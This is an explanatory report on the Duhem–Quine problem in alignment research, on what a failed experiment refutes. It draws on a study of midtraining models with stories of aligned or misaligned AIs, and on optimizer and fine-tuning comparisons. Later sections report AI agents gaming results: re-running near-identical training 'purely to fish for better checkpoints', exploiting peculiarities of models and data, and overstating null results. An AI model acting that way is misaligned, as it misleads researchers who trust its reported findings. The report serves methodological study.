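# What a Failed Machine Learning Experiment Refutes: The Duhem–Quine Problem in Alignment Research

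## What does a failed machine learning experiment test?

The Duhem–Quine problem, named after the French physicist Pierre Duhem and the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine, is the difficulty of deciding what to blame when a prediction fails. Scientists can rarely test a hypothesis alone. To derive a prediction from it, they need further assumptions about instruments, conditions and measurement. If the prediction is wrong, the fault may lie in the hypothesis or in any of those assumptions. The problem arises in machine learning whenever a new training method fails to beat an older one. This report examines the problem in alignment research, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend.

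### A training method with no gain

In March 2026 Tomek Korbak and eight colleagues described such a failure in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* Language models learn from internet text, some of which describes AI systems that deceive people or escape their control. A model trained on many such stories might learn to predict that AIs act that way, and then act that way itself. Stories about well-behaved AIs might likewise make a model behave better. Tice and colleagues (2026) had found evidence for both effects. Korbak's team wanted to know whether they would also appear in a model trained more like a commercial product.

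The team took a model the size of OpenAI's o4-mini that had finished pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and made three versions of it. They trained the first on about 230,000 documents, some 340 million tokens (word pieces), in which an AI has a chance to misbehave but picks the aligned action. They trained the second on an equally large set of documents in which the AI picks the misaligned action. The third skipped this extra stage, called midtraining, and served as the baseline for comparison. All three then went through the same reasoning training, which ended with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to problems in areas such as mathematics and coding.

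On multiple-choice questions close to the training documents, the three models ranked as expected, with the version trained on aligned stories best and the misaligned version worst. On tests where the model acts as an agent, such as coding tasks it can pass only by cheating, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

The prediction that they would help rested on the idea about stories and on a good deal else:

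- Fictional scenarios were the right kind of document, as opposed to, say, demonstrations of good behaviour or the text of the rules the model should follow.
- 340 million tokens were enough.
- Midtraining was early enough, and the same documents mixed into pretraining would not have left a deeper mark.
- The reasoning training that came afterwards did not wash the effect out.
- A model of this size can carry a lesson from stories over to its own actions.
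- The agent tests measured alignment, and finely enough to show a difference.
- The training and scoring code did what the researchers thought it did.

Korbak's team suggests varying the kind of document, the amount and the point of insertion, and remains "excited" about shaping a model's tendencies before reinforcement learning. The scores are consistent with that optimism, but also with the sceptical view that such shaping does not last.

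### What follows from the failure

Some notation makes the position exact. Let C stand for the core idea: the claim a method rests on, which its authors would keep while changing everything else. Here C is roughly "what a model reads about AIs before its final training shapes how it later acts". Each decision behind the list above is an auxiliary choice, one that the researchers had to make in order to run the experiment but that forms no part of the core idea. The assumption that a given choice was adequate is an auxiliary hypothesis. All the choices together make up the setup, and S stands for "the setup was adequate to show the effect if the core idea is right". F is the failure, the observed absence of the predicted result. Then:

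```
If C and S, then not F.
F.
Therefore not (C and S).
```

The last line is equivalent to "not C, or not S". Concluding "not C" requires S as a further premise, which the experiment did not supply.

S combines several hypotheses. If these are the seven auxiliary hypotheses listed above, then adding C makes eight statements, each true or false, with 256 possible combinations of truth values. The failure rules out only the combination in which all eight are true. C is true in 127 of the remaining 255. These counts are not probabilities, since some combinations are far more believable than others, but they show how little we can deduce from the failure without some judgement about the auxiliaries.

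Other results from the same experiment can narrow the possible explanations for the failure. The multiple-choice scores still differed in the expected direction after the reasoning training, so the documents did change the model. It would therefore be hard to argue that a bug kept the model from learning them or that the later training erased all their effects. Other explanations remain possible. For example, the documents may have taught the model only to answer questions about AIs in stories, and we would still have to decide whether that counts against C or against the choice of documents, which is the original question.

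### Duhem's argument from physics

Duhem reached this conclusion from cases in optics in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, a chapter of his 1906 book *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory*. F. E. Neumann had assumed that the vibration in polarized light runs parallel to the plane of polarization. If so, a beam reflected from glass at 45 degrees should interfere with the incoming beam and produce alternating dark and light bands. O. Wiener set out to refute Neumann, found no bands, and concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed, among much else, that the intensity of light corresponds to the mean kinetic energy of the vibration. Henri Poincaré showed that one could keep Neumann's assumption by letting intensity correspond to the mean potential energy instead, much as a machine learning researcher might keep a hypothesis by blaming the metric.

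Duhem concluded that when a prediction fails, the physicist learns that at least one hypothesis in the group is unacceptable, "but the experiment does not designate which one should be changed". He compared the physicist to a doctor, who must infer where an illness lies from symptoms of the whole body, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel.

Machine learning falls somewhere between the two. Like the watchmaker, a researcher can examine one part at a time, for example by doubling the data, holding everything else fixed and running the experiment again, though this is expensive on a large model. But nobody can test the core idea without any data, model or metric. Particle physicists have taken the piecemeal approach a long way. *Model Choice and Crucial Tests* (2018), a study of the discovery of the Higgs boson, describes how they test each auxiliary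 hypothesis under several conditions, in some cases before the collider existed, and compare rival theories against identical auxiliaries. This doesn't close the logical gap, but it makes it much harder to blame the instruments. A comparable test in the OpenAI case would use another set of documents, equally large and already known to change how a model acts as an agent. If that change survived the same reasoning training and showed up on the same tests, there would be less reason to suspect the amount of data, the timing or the tests.

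Duhem also denied that an experiment can prove a theory by eliminating its rival. The standard example of such a "crucial experiment" was Léon Foucault's measurement of the speed of light in water. Light should travel faster in water than in air if it consists of projectiles, as Newton held, and slower if it consists of waves. Foucault found that it travels slower, and the physicist François Arago considered the question settled. Duhem objected first that the result refuted only Newton's system of optics as a whole, including its assumptions about how matter attracts and repels the particles. Someone could have built another system on projectiles that agreed with Foucault's result. Second, even if the experiment had refuted projectiles themselves, it would have established waves only if there were no third possibility, and James Clerk Maxwell had shown that light might be a periodic electrical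 disturbance. Similarly, if one training method does worse than another, that does not prove the theory behind the better one.

Logic alone does not determine which hypothesis to blame for a failed prediction, so Duhem held that scientists must also use "good sense". He imagined two physicists facing the same failed prediction. The first keeps the fundamental hypotheses and adds corrections around them, while the second rejects a fundamental hypothesis. Neither makes a logical error, but the first may be defending a theory that can't be saved, or the second may be giving one up too soon, and in time the scientific community can usually tell. Jean-Baptiste Biot defended the projectile theory for years with one correction after another, and gave it up after Foucault's experiment. Duhem wrote that logic did not force Biot to do so, but that holding out longer would have shown a lack of good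 sense.

Duhem's appeal to good sense plausibly describes how such disputes end, but it offers little guidance, and Duhem himself called the reasons of good sense vague and uncertain. Gillies (1995), in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, accepts the notion but treats it as the start of an analysis. He also notes the awkward fact that Duhem rejected atomism, Maxwell's electrodynamics and Einstein's relativity.

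### Neptune and Mercury

Two episodes from astronomy show how hard it can be to judge in advance which hypothesis is at fault. In the first half of the nineteenth century, the observed orbit of Uranus did not match the one astronomers had calculated from Newton's laws and auxiliary hypotheses, including one about how many planets there were. John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier kept Newton's laws and rejected the assumed number of planets. They calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to disturb Uranus in the observed way, and in 1846 observers found Neptune within a degree of the predicted place.

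Mercury presented a similar difficulty, because its perihelion, the point of its orbit nearest the Sun, was advancing slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted. Leverrier tried the same remedy and postulated a planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the Sun, but no one could find it. In 1898 Simon Newcomb put the discrepancy at 41.24 seconds of arc per century, give or take 2.09, which is less than an eightieth of a degree. The satisfactory explanation came in 1915 from Einstein's general theory of relativity, which replaced Newton's theory and gave a figure of 42.89 seconds. Gillies remarks that it would have seemed reasonable to explain such a small discrepancy by altering an auxiliary assumption instead.

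The same astronomer twice proposed a new planet to explain the same kind of anomaly in the same theory, and was right once. The form of the two failures didn't show which proposal was right, and observers found out only by pointing telescopes at the places where the planets should have been. A rescue hypothesis, an auxiliary hypothesis added after a failure to keep the core idea, can therefore be good science. But a successful rescue doesn't vindicate the core idea for good, since Newton's theory was false even though observers found Neptune.

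The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* takes the cases of Uranus and Mercury as evidence that good sense is little help in choosing which hypothesis to reject. That seems right about the time when Leverrier had to decide, since he had no obvious reason to treat Mercury differently from Uranus. It is less persuasive about the following decades, when astronomers' continued failure to find Vulcan was itself evidence against the planet's existence.

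### Quine's wider claim

In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), Quine extended Duhem's point to everything people believe. He pictured our beliefs as a single fabric that touches experience only at the edges. "The unit of empirical significance is the whole of science", he wrote. On this view, a person can go on believing any statement, whatever the evidence, by giving up enough other beliefs, for example by dismissing an observation as a hallucination or even revising the laws of logic. For the same reason, he held that no statement is safe from revision.

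Duhem's and Quine's views differ in scope and strength, though people often combine them as "the Duhem–Quine thesis". Duhem was writing about physics and expressly exempted physiology, while Quine included mathematics and logic. Duhem thought an experiment tests a limited group of hypotheses, whereas Quine extended the group to all of knowledge. Gillies objects to Quine's version that Adams and Leverrier relied on many assumptions when they calculated the orbit of Uranus, but not on the assumption that bees collect nectar to make honey. To decide what to revise, Duhem relied on good sense, while Quine appealed to pragmatic considerations such as disturbing the system as little as possible.

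*The Duhem Thesis* (Ariew, 1984) separates two claims that are often combined under the name "Duhem–Quine thesis". The first is that observation cannot refute an empirical statement on its own, because empirical statements are interconnected. The second is that a person can always keep a statement by adjusting another. Duhem held at most the first. He allowed that either of his two physicists might restore agreement with experiment, but he did not say that either was certain to. *Le holisme de Duhem contre la thèse de Duhem-Quine* (Cabot, 2021) goes further and argues that hypotheses remain falsifiable on Duhem's account, though not on Quine's.

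Adolf Grünbaum made a well-known objection to the claim that a hypothesis can always be rescued. In *The Duhemian Argument*, Grünbaum (1959) pointed out that logic does not guarantee a rescue. Suppose a hypothesis C and its auxiliaries predict one result and observers find another, F. Dropping an auxiliary is not enough to save C. One needs a revised set of auxiliaries that, together with C, entails F, and whether a non-trivial set exists has to be shown case by case. A trivial set always exists, because C and "if C, then F" together entail F, but the added premise amounts to the claim that if the idea is right, this run was bound to fail, without explaining why. Grünbaum aimed the objection at Duhem, but Ariew argues that it does not apply to Duhem's view but does apply to Quine's. Quine conceded in a letter to Grünbaum that the thesis as he had used it was "probably trivial".

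The philosopher Larry Laudan objected to Quine in 1990 that being able to keep a belief is no evidence that keeping it is reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies on Quine's behalf that the standards of reasonable belief are also open to revision. Nobody defends alignment midtraining after a failed training run by revising logic or by claiming that the researchers hallucinated their scores. The dispute is over whether the fault lies in the data, the model, the timing, the tests or the code, and Duhem's modest thesis is enough to make that choice a problem. Grünbaum's point also applies here, so anyone who blames the setup should make a claim that someone can check, such as "ten times as many documents would produce a gain on these tests". Saying only that "something was wrong with the training data" is close to the trivial rescue.

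### A separate problem about successes

The word "underdetermination" also covers a different problem, that several theories may fit the same data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this contrastive underdetermination and calls Duhem's problem holist underdetermination. Duhem's problem is which belief to give up after a prediction fails, whereas contrastive underdetermination arises even when every prediction has succeeded.

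OpenAI's experiment contains an example of each. The flat scores on the agent tests raise Duhem's problem. On a set of chat tests, the model trained on aligned stories did as well as the baseline or better. That result alone would fit two explanations equally well, that good examples teach good behaviour or that any training text about alignment makes the subject more salient to a model. A control run with misaligned stories helped to separate them, because that model scored about as well on most of the chat tests and better on one. For the agent tests, the remedy is to check the auxiliary assumptions.

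### Implementation, method, agenda

How much a failure refutes also depends on whether one takes it to be a failure of the implementation, the method, or the agenda. If the implementation failed, this version, with these data and this model, did not produce the effect. If the method failed, the technique does not work in any reasonable version. An agenda is a line of research that spans many methods with a shared core idea and outlives any one of them. If the agenda failed, the whole approach is mistaken.

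The agent tests in OpenAI's experiment support the claim about the implementation about as well as a single experiment can. A claim about the method would be that midtraining on stories of aligned AIs does not improve the behaviour of agents, whatever the quantity or the model, but the evidence comes from only one quantity and one model size. The agenda is to shape a model's tendencies before reinforcement learning by whatever means. Korbak's team remains hopeful about the agenda, but a reader could accept all of the team's data and still disagree.

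A second case shows how easily an explanation can shift from one level to another. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 searched for better ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. Scores run from 0 (the strong model ends up no better than its weak teacher) to 1 (it reaches its best possible performance). Two human researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23 on a pair of small open models, while the copies of Claude reached 0.97. Anthropic then tried the copies' best method on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training systems, and found no statistically significant improvement.

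Anthropic suggests that this may reflect the limits of an early trial "rather than something more fundamental", since the scoring was simple and the trial covered only one idea. If the simple scoring is to blame, the fault is in the implementation and the method may be fine. The second reason defends the agenda, since some other product of automated research might have worked, but not the method that failed. Anthropic also observes that its automated researchers tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they work with. If that happened here, the method was never general, and its high score on the small models overstated how good it was.

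Which statements belong to the core idea, C, and which to the auxiliary hypotheses, S, depends on the level being defended. "Stories are a good way to teach a model how AIs behave" is part of the core idea for someone who defends alignment midtraining as Tice and colleagues practised it. For someone who defends the agenda, it is an auxiliary hypothesis they can give up without much regret if demonstrations or written rules work better. At higher levels, more statements move from C into S, so there are more auxiliary hypotheses to blame for a failure before blaming the core idea.

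## Which choices of setup can make a sound method fail?

Blaming the setup for a failure is reasonable only if setups sometimes hide the effect of a sound method. Machine learning researchers have documented many such cases, usually by repeating a disputed comparison with one choice changed. Much of this evidence concerns optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters during training, because many teams have compared the same few optimizers under different conditions. Testing an optimizer involves most of the auxiliary choices that researchers face when testing an alignment method.

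### Scientific, nuisance and fixed hyperparameters

A hyperparameter is a setting a researcher chooses before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how far the parameters move at each step. *Deep Learning Tuning Playbook* (Godbole, Dahl and colleagues, 2023), a Google guide, sorts hyperparameters by their role in a given experiment. A scientific hyperparameter is one whose effect the researcher wants to measure. A nuisance hyperparameter needs separate tuning for each value of the scientific one, or the comparison is unfair. A fixed hyperparameter keeps the same value throughout.

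The guide's example is a test of whether a network with more layers makes fewer errors. The number of layers is the scientific hyperparameter, and the learning rate is a nuisance hyperparameter because the best rate generally depends on the architecture. The activation function, the nonlinear step between layers, can be fixed if earlier experiments showed that the best choice does not depend on depth, or if the researcher accepts a conclusion limited to that one function.

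When researchers test a new method, the scientific choice is whether to use it, and all the other hyperparameters are nuisances or fixed. Let N(h) be the new method's score when the other hyperparameters have the values h, and B(h) the baseline's score. There are then two ways to compare them:

```
Tuned separately:  (best N(h) over all h) - (best B(h) over all h)
Fixed at h0:       N(h0) - B(h0)
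```

A new method can lose to a baseline when both use the same hyperparameters, h0, yet win when each is tuned separately. This can happen if the new method works best at a low learning rate, the baseline works best at a high one, and the researcher fixes a high rate for both. Inferring "no gain" from "no gain at h0" therefore requires the auxiliary hypothesis that h0 suits both methods about equally well. This is why fixed hyperparameters "create caveats for any conclusions", as Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance* puts it.

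A researcher with unlimited resources could avoid these caveats by tuning every hyperparameter. When resources are limited, tuning more hyperparameters means tuning each less thoroughly, which can also lead to a wrong conclusion. Google therefore recommends fixing a hyperparameter when the caveat is less of a burden than tuning it. Google also advises that if the best result lies near the edge of the range searched, the range was probably too narrow, and readers can check a failed experiment for this.

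### Tuning

The range of settings searched can change which method looks better, as an older dispute about image classifiers shows. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses one learning rate for all parameters. Adam gives each parameter its own step size. It divides a running average of the parameter's gradient (the slope of the error) by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient, with a small constant ε added to the divisor to prevent division by zero. Wilson and colleagues had concluded that SGD outperforms Adam. Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, reproduced one of their experiments, which trained the image network VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. SGD reached the higher accuracy when they varied the learning rate and left Adam's other settings at their defaults. When they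 also varied ε, all the optimizers did about equally well.

The second grid did not put Adam ahead, but it contradicted the conclusion that Adam is worse. Significance tests did not reveal the problem, because they measure the noise within a grid and not the effect of choosing a different one. ε might matter because, when it is large compared with the square root it is added to, the divisor is nearly the same for every parameter and Adam behaves much like SGD with momentum. Keeping ε at its default value excluded those settings.

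Bell, Kampman and colleagues revisited the same experiment in *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (2022), mapping the results across settings instead of looking for the best one. They sampled 96 combinations of learning rate and ε, used the same learning rate for both optimizers each time, and fitted a statistical model to predict the results between the sampled points. SGD performed better over a broad middle range of learning rates. Adam performed better below about 0.001 and, less certainly, at very high rates. The learning rate explained about 99% of the variation in the gap between the optimizers, and ε explained almost none.

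That seems to conflict with Cooper and colleagues, but the two teams made different comparisons. Cooper's team compared each optimizer at its own best setting, while Bell's map shows the difference at a shared setting, N(h0) - B(h0), for many values of h0. Bell's team also tried no ε above 0.0001, which may be too small to make Adam behave like SGD. The two studies agree that, with good settings, the choice of optimizer makes little difference to accuracy in this experiment.

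Hyperparameters can also interact. Researchers had reported that networks trained on large batches, with many examples per step, do worse on new data. When Bell and colleagues varied batch size and learning rate together, accuracy held up on two datasets as long as the learning rate rose with the batch size. Anyone who had increased only the batch size would have blamed it for the lower accuracy. However, the formal evidence for the interaction was weak, because the data were less than twice as probable under a model with the interaction as under one without it.

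Those experiments used small image networks. For language models, the usual baseline is AdamW, a variant of Adam, and developers of rival optimizers have often claimed that theirs are twice as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten rivals on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, tuning each optimizer separately. It measured speed mainly by how much training text an optimizer needs to reach a given loss, or prediction error. Many developers had taken their AdamW baseline from the published recipe for GPT-3, and tuning only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast. No rival was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW.

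Semenov and colleagues found that the optimizers Mars and AdEMAMix beat Muon, which rescales the update to a whole matrix of parameters at once, but Wen and colleagues found Muon well ahead of Mars. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to batch size, since Semenov's most thoroughly tuned runs used batches of at most 0.1 million tokens and their own used at least 0.4 million. They think the batch sizes reflect the hardware each team had, so the number of processors available may have helped determine which optimizer looked better.

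In the GPT-3 recipe, poor tuning of the baseline made new methods look better than they were. A new method can also look worse than it is, because researchers have had years to learn which settings suit the old one. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) reports that picking one setting at random from a prepared pool, instead of the best one, worsened Muon's result on a measure of validation performance by 13.66% on average, and AdamW's by 7.52%. A team that tries Muon once with guessed settings is therefore more likely to underrate it than to underrate AdamW.

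### Model size

A sound method can appear to fail at scale if its hyperparameters aren't adjusted for model size. In the experiments of Wen and colleagues, the speedup of the best optimizers over AdamW shrank from 1.4 times at 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. Larger models need different hyperparameters, and Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, suspected that this explained the mixed findings. For Muon and similar optimizers, they worked out how to change the learning rate as layers get wider so that each step changes a layer's output by about the same amount. With those rules, and with weight decay (a pull on the parameters towards zero) reduced in proportion to width, the speedup stayed near 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but it quickly disappeared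 with incorrect scaling.

Small errors in tuning have such large effects because loss falls very slowly as compute increases. If L is the loss, K the compute and α an exponent of about 0.05, then:

```
L is proportional to K^(-α)
so  dK/K = -(1/α) × dL/L
```

When 1/α is 20, making up for a loss that is 2% too high takes about 40% more compute. A slightly wrong learning rate can raise the loss by that much, which would cancel a 1.4x speedup.

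Neither study settles whether the advantage really declines with size. Wen and colleagues extrapolated their hyperparameters for the largest model from smaller ones, so Qiu's explanation could be right. But they measured the 1.1 speedup on models trained with eight times the usual amount of text per parameter, while Qiu and colleagues used the amount that makes the best use of a given compute budget, so the difference in data could also be the cause. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) found that Muon reached a lower training loss than AdamW on models of 30 and 72 billion parameters. Muon evidently keeps some advantage at those sizes, but the gap in loss does not show whether the speedup is closer to 1.1 or 1.4.

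Whether an alignment method harms or improves a model can depend on the model's size. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) trained models of several sizes on people's choices between pairs of answers, then gave them seven standard language tests without worked examples. The training lowered the average accuracy of the small models but raised that of the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. A researcher with access only to small models would have concluded that this kind of training makes models less capable, and Bai's team warned against such naive extrapolation in a footnote.

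*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (September 2026) tests a form of midtraining for reducing misaligned behaviour, using three sizes of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 model. The method had no consistent effect at 30 billion parameters and worked at 120 billion. At 550 billion, it reduced misalignment in situations unlike the training data, but not noticeably in similar ones. The researchers had tuned the amount and type of documents, among other things, only at 120 billion, and they conclude that model size is probably not the most important factor.

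If they had tried only the 30-billion-parameter model with these settings, they would have reported a failure. The natural excuse would have been that the method needs a larger model, but this would have been misleading, because going from 120 to 550 billion parameters made the results worse. The same doubt applies to OpenAI's midtraining experiment, which used only one model size.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that some safety properties improve as models grow, some get worse, and many stay flat or give mixed results, often depending on the method. Moral self-correction, a model's ability to avoid harmful answers when told to, improves with size but emerges only at about 22 billion parameters, so tests limited to smaller models would have missed it. But anyone who blames a failure on a model's small size needs evidence about the property in question, because the average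 trend gives no reason to expect a larger model to do better.

### Architecture and training data

*When and Why Muon Wins* (2026) compares Muon with SGD on a small image network and three language models. On the image network, both reached an accuracy of about 91.5%. On the largest language model, with 1.34 billion parameters, Muon ended with a validation loss of 3.22 and SGD with 6.22. A team that tested Muon only on images would have found no gain. But the two tests differ in data and task as well as architecture, so they do not show which of these caused the gain.

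The amount of training data can change which optimizer works best, even when the architecture stays the same. Wen and colleagues found that Muon performed best when models trained on roughly 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb. At eight times that amount, two other optimizers, Kron and Soap, outperformed it.

Sometimes the choice of dataset makes an entire experiment fail. Bell and colleagues trained 42 networks on Tiny ImageNet, a harder collection of photographs. Of these, 22 learned the training images almost perfectly, but none classified more than 1% of the test images correctly. Bell's team attributed this to overfitting, meaning that the networks had memorized the training images instead of learning something general. No one would conclude that such networks can't classify photographs, because so much independent evidence shows that they can. A new alignment method usually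 has no such record, so researchers could easily abandon it after an equally bad setup.

### Code errors and weak baselines

The standard way to teach a language model to reason is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates worked solutions, followed by reinforcement learning (RL) with rewards for correct answers. Several teams had reported better results from "mixed-policy" methods, which blend the two stages. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) found in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* that errors in shared software had weakened the two-stage baseline in many of these comparisons.

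The more serious error was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. Such libraries save memory by dividing a batch of examples into smaller pieces and adding up their gradients before updating the model. From September 2024, when one memory-saving option was on, DeepSpeed used only the first piece's gradients in the update. Training continued without an error message, and the model still learned, but from a fraction of the examples.

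A second error was that some programs averaged the loss within each piece and then averaged those results, regardless of how many tokens each piece contained. Suppose one piece has 10 tokens with an average loss of 2, and another has 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 1. The correct average is about 1.01, but the faulty method gives 1.5 because it weights the short piece as heavily as the long one.

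Correcting both errors raised the average score of a model trained with SFT alone from 48.3 to 54.0, close to the 53.8 that Limozin and colleagues obtained with independent software. The DeepSpeed error accounted for most of the gain. With RL added, the corrected baseline averaged 57.0 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 53.2 for the best of five mixed-policy methods. Outside mathematics, one of the five, SRFT, still scored higher than the corrected baseline, by 62.5 to 59.9.

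The old method was therefore sound, though it had seemed to fail. The mixed-policy methods ran on software without DeepSpeed's error, so the error lowered only the baseline's scores. Several papers agreed, but they had followed the same SFT setup, and counting papers overstates the evidence when they share a fault.

SRFT made a different mistake. It trained its SFT baseline with a learning rate ten times lower and a batch twice as large. When Limozin and colleagues repeated this with correct code, the baseline scored 48.3, exactly the score that the software errors had produced with better hyperparameters. Nobody could have told from the score alone whether the cause was a bug or a bad learning rate.

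The model family mattered too. The results above are for a version of Alibaba's Qwen whose pretraining had emphasized mathematics. On Meta's general-purpose Llama, the best mixed-policy method scored 21.5, compared with 43.7 for the corrected baseline. Llama had been trained on little mathematics, so at first the mixed-policy methods received almost no reward to learn from. Earlier researchers had also given Llama a simplified prompt because, they reported, it could not follow the full one. After correct fine-tuning, it followed the full prompt without difficulty, so the earlier failure was probably due to poor training rather than a limitation of the model.

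### What to measure, when, and how often

Even with identical training runs, the choice of metric can change which method wins. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Muon beat AdamW in all 20 paired comparisons of test loss after training on equal amounts of data. Given equal training time, Muon led on image models but AdamW led on language models, because Muon's calculations took up more than half of the training time. That result depends partly on the code, since Wen and colleagues note that a good implementation can reduce the extra computation to less than 10%. Researchers also dispute the metrics for sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal activations down into features, where the choice of features also matters.

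The timing of a comparison can matter just as much. Researchers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, and the loss curves of two optimizers may then cross, sometimes more than once. On the image network in *When and Why Muon Wins*, Muon was ahead until the learning rate dropped at epoch 80 (an epoch is one pass through the data), and SGD then caught up. A researcher who stops a disappointing run early may therefore discard the method that would have performed best by the end of training.

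Chance can also make a sound method fail. A random seed is the number from which a program generates all its random choices, such as the initial parameters and the order of the examples. The preprint of *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* compares Adam and SGD using many seeds, which also determined which hyperparameters the search tried. With one seed Adam won by 92.06% to 90.46%, and with another SGD won by 92.19% to 91.38%. Averaging over tests reduces the noise. In one configuration of the SFT baseline, Limozin and colleagues found a standard deviation across three seeds of 2.4 points on a single mathematics competition, but only 0.9 on the average of six tests. Falling one point short on a single small test in a single run is therefore hardly any evidence against a method.

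### The experimenter

Someone has to make these choices and decide when a method has had a fair trial, and AI agents now do some of this work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days, $3,000 in model usage and access to GPUs. The researchers who had written those papers then reviewed the agents' work and rejected both submissions.

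One question was how to detect when new data differ from the data a model for tabular data had relied on. The agent tried six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, with 110 hours left before the original deadline. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the human researchers, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". An AI reviewer the agent had consulted made the same objection: "a null over six hand-designed statistics does not establish no advantage". The agent revised the text over ten rounds of review but did not change its approach, and it finished with 59% of its usage budget unused.

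The agents had the technical skill to run hundreds of experiments and repair nearly every fault in their computing environment, but they were poor at judging whether a test was strong enough to count against an idea. Kirgis and colleagues found that the agents rejected reasonable hypotheses after tests on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets. Because the agents tried their most ambitious ideas first, these rejections left them with their weakest. A repeat of one task with GPT-5.6 Sol showed many of the same problems.

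The study covers only two research questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis's team acknowledges that requiring the agents to submit a paper may have encouraged the negative conclusion. The study also does not show that any of the rejected approaches would have worked.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to find a training technique as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in its training data, tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments. GPT-6 Astra built its method on a partial version of SDPO and got the highest score of any model tested, though still below the original result. Since SDPO had already worked for others, Fable's failure probably came from its implementation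 or its tests.

Agents can also make a useless method look good. The two models that had not seen the SDPO paper repeated almost identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a better score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Both errors become more common when experiments are easy to run, and a list of methods that an agent has "ruled out" is weak evidence without a record of how hard it tried. It helps to have the agent first reproduce a method that is known to work. If it can't, its failures with unfamiliar methods should carry little weight.

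### What it costs to vary each choice

Some auxiliary hypotheses are easy to check, and others are beyond the means of almost everyone.

| Auxiliary choice | What it takes to vary it |
|---|---|
| Metric | Score the saved models or outputs again, with no new training |
| Moment of comparison | Score saved checkpoints, or train for longer |
| Random seed | Repeat the same run |
| Learning rate, batch size and similar settings | One run per value, for the new method and the baseline |
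| Code | Repeat the experiment in independently written software |
| Training data | Collect or generate new data, then train again |
| Architecture or model family | Train another model and tune it again |
| Model size | Train a larger model and tune it again, at a steeply rising cost |

Most of these compute requirements are multiples of what a single run needs, so what is practical on a small model may be impractical on a large one. Limozin and colleagues ran their own baseline with three seeds but reproduced two of the mixed-policy methods with only one seed each because of the compute required. Hyperparameters can also interact, and testing them in combination takes many more runs. Trying every combination of five values for each of four hyperparameters takes 625 runs per method. Wen and colleagues avoided this by changing one hyperparameter at a time until no change helped, and Bell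 and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate results for combinations they hadn't run. Both shortcuts can miss a good combination.

Model size is the hardest choice to vary. Training compute grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a model ten times larger takes about a hundred times as much compute to train if the number of tokens per parameter stays the same. Rules like those of Qiu and colleagues can save most of the tuning on the larger model, but someone still has to train it. The results at 30 and 550 billion parameters in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* also show that settings found at one size may not suit another. Few researchers outside the largest companies can train a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. When a method's defenders expect it to work only on models more capable than any that exist, nobody can yet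 test that explanation for its failure.

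## How far should failure lower confidence in the core idea?

A faulty setup can hide a real effect, so a failed experiment normally makes the core idea less probable without refuting it. How much less probable depends mainly on how much reason the researchers had to trust the setup, and on what they would have expected to see if the idea were false. They can use Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, to calculate the drop from those judgements.

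### The simplest case

Let P(C) be the prior, the probability that someone gives the core idea before the experiment, and P(S) the probability that the setup is adequate. P(C|F) is the posterior, the probability of C given the failure. According to Bayes' theorem,

```
P(C|F) = P(F|C) × P(C) / P(F)
```

where P(F|C) is the probability of failure if the core idea is right. Suppose that the experiment succeeds if C and S are both true and fails otherwise. Suppose also that C and S are independent, meaning that learning whether one is true would not change the probability of the other. If the core idea is right, the experiment then fails only when the setup is inadequate, so P(F|C) = 1 − P(S). The overall probability of success is P(C)P(S), so P(F) = 1 − P(C)P(S). Therefore:

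```
P(C|F) = P(C)(1 − P(S)) / (1 − P(C)P(S))
```

For an idea that starts out as likely to be true as false, the posterior depends heavily on the setup:

| P(S) before | Chance of success before | P(C) after failure | P(S) after failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.82 |

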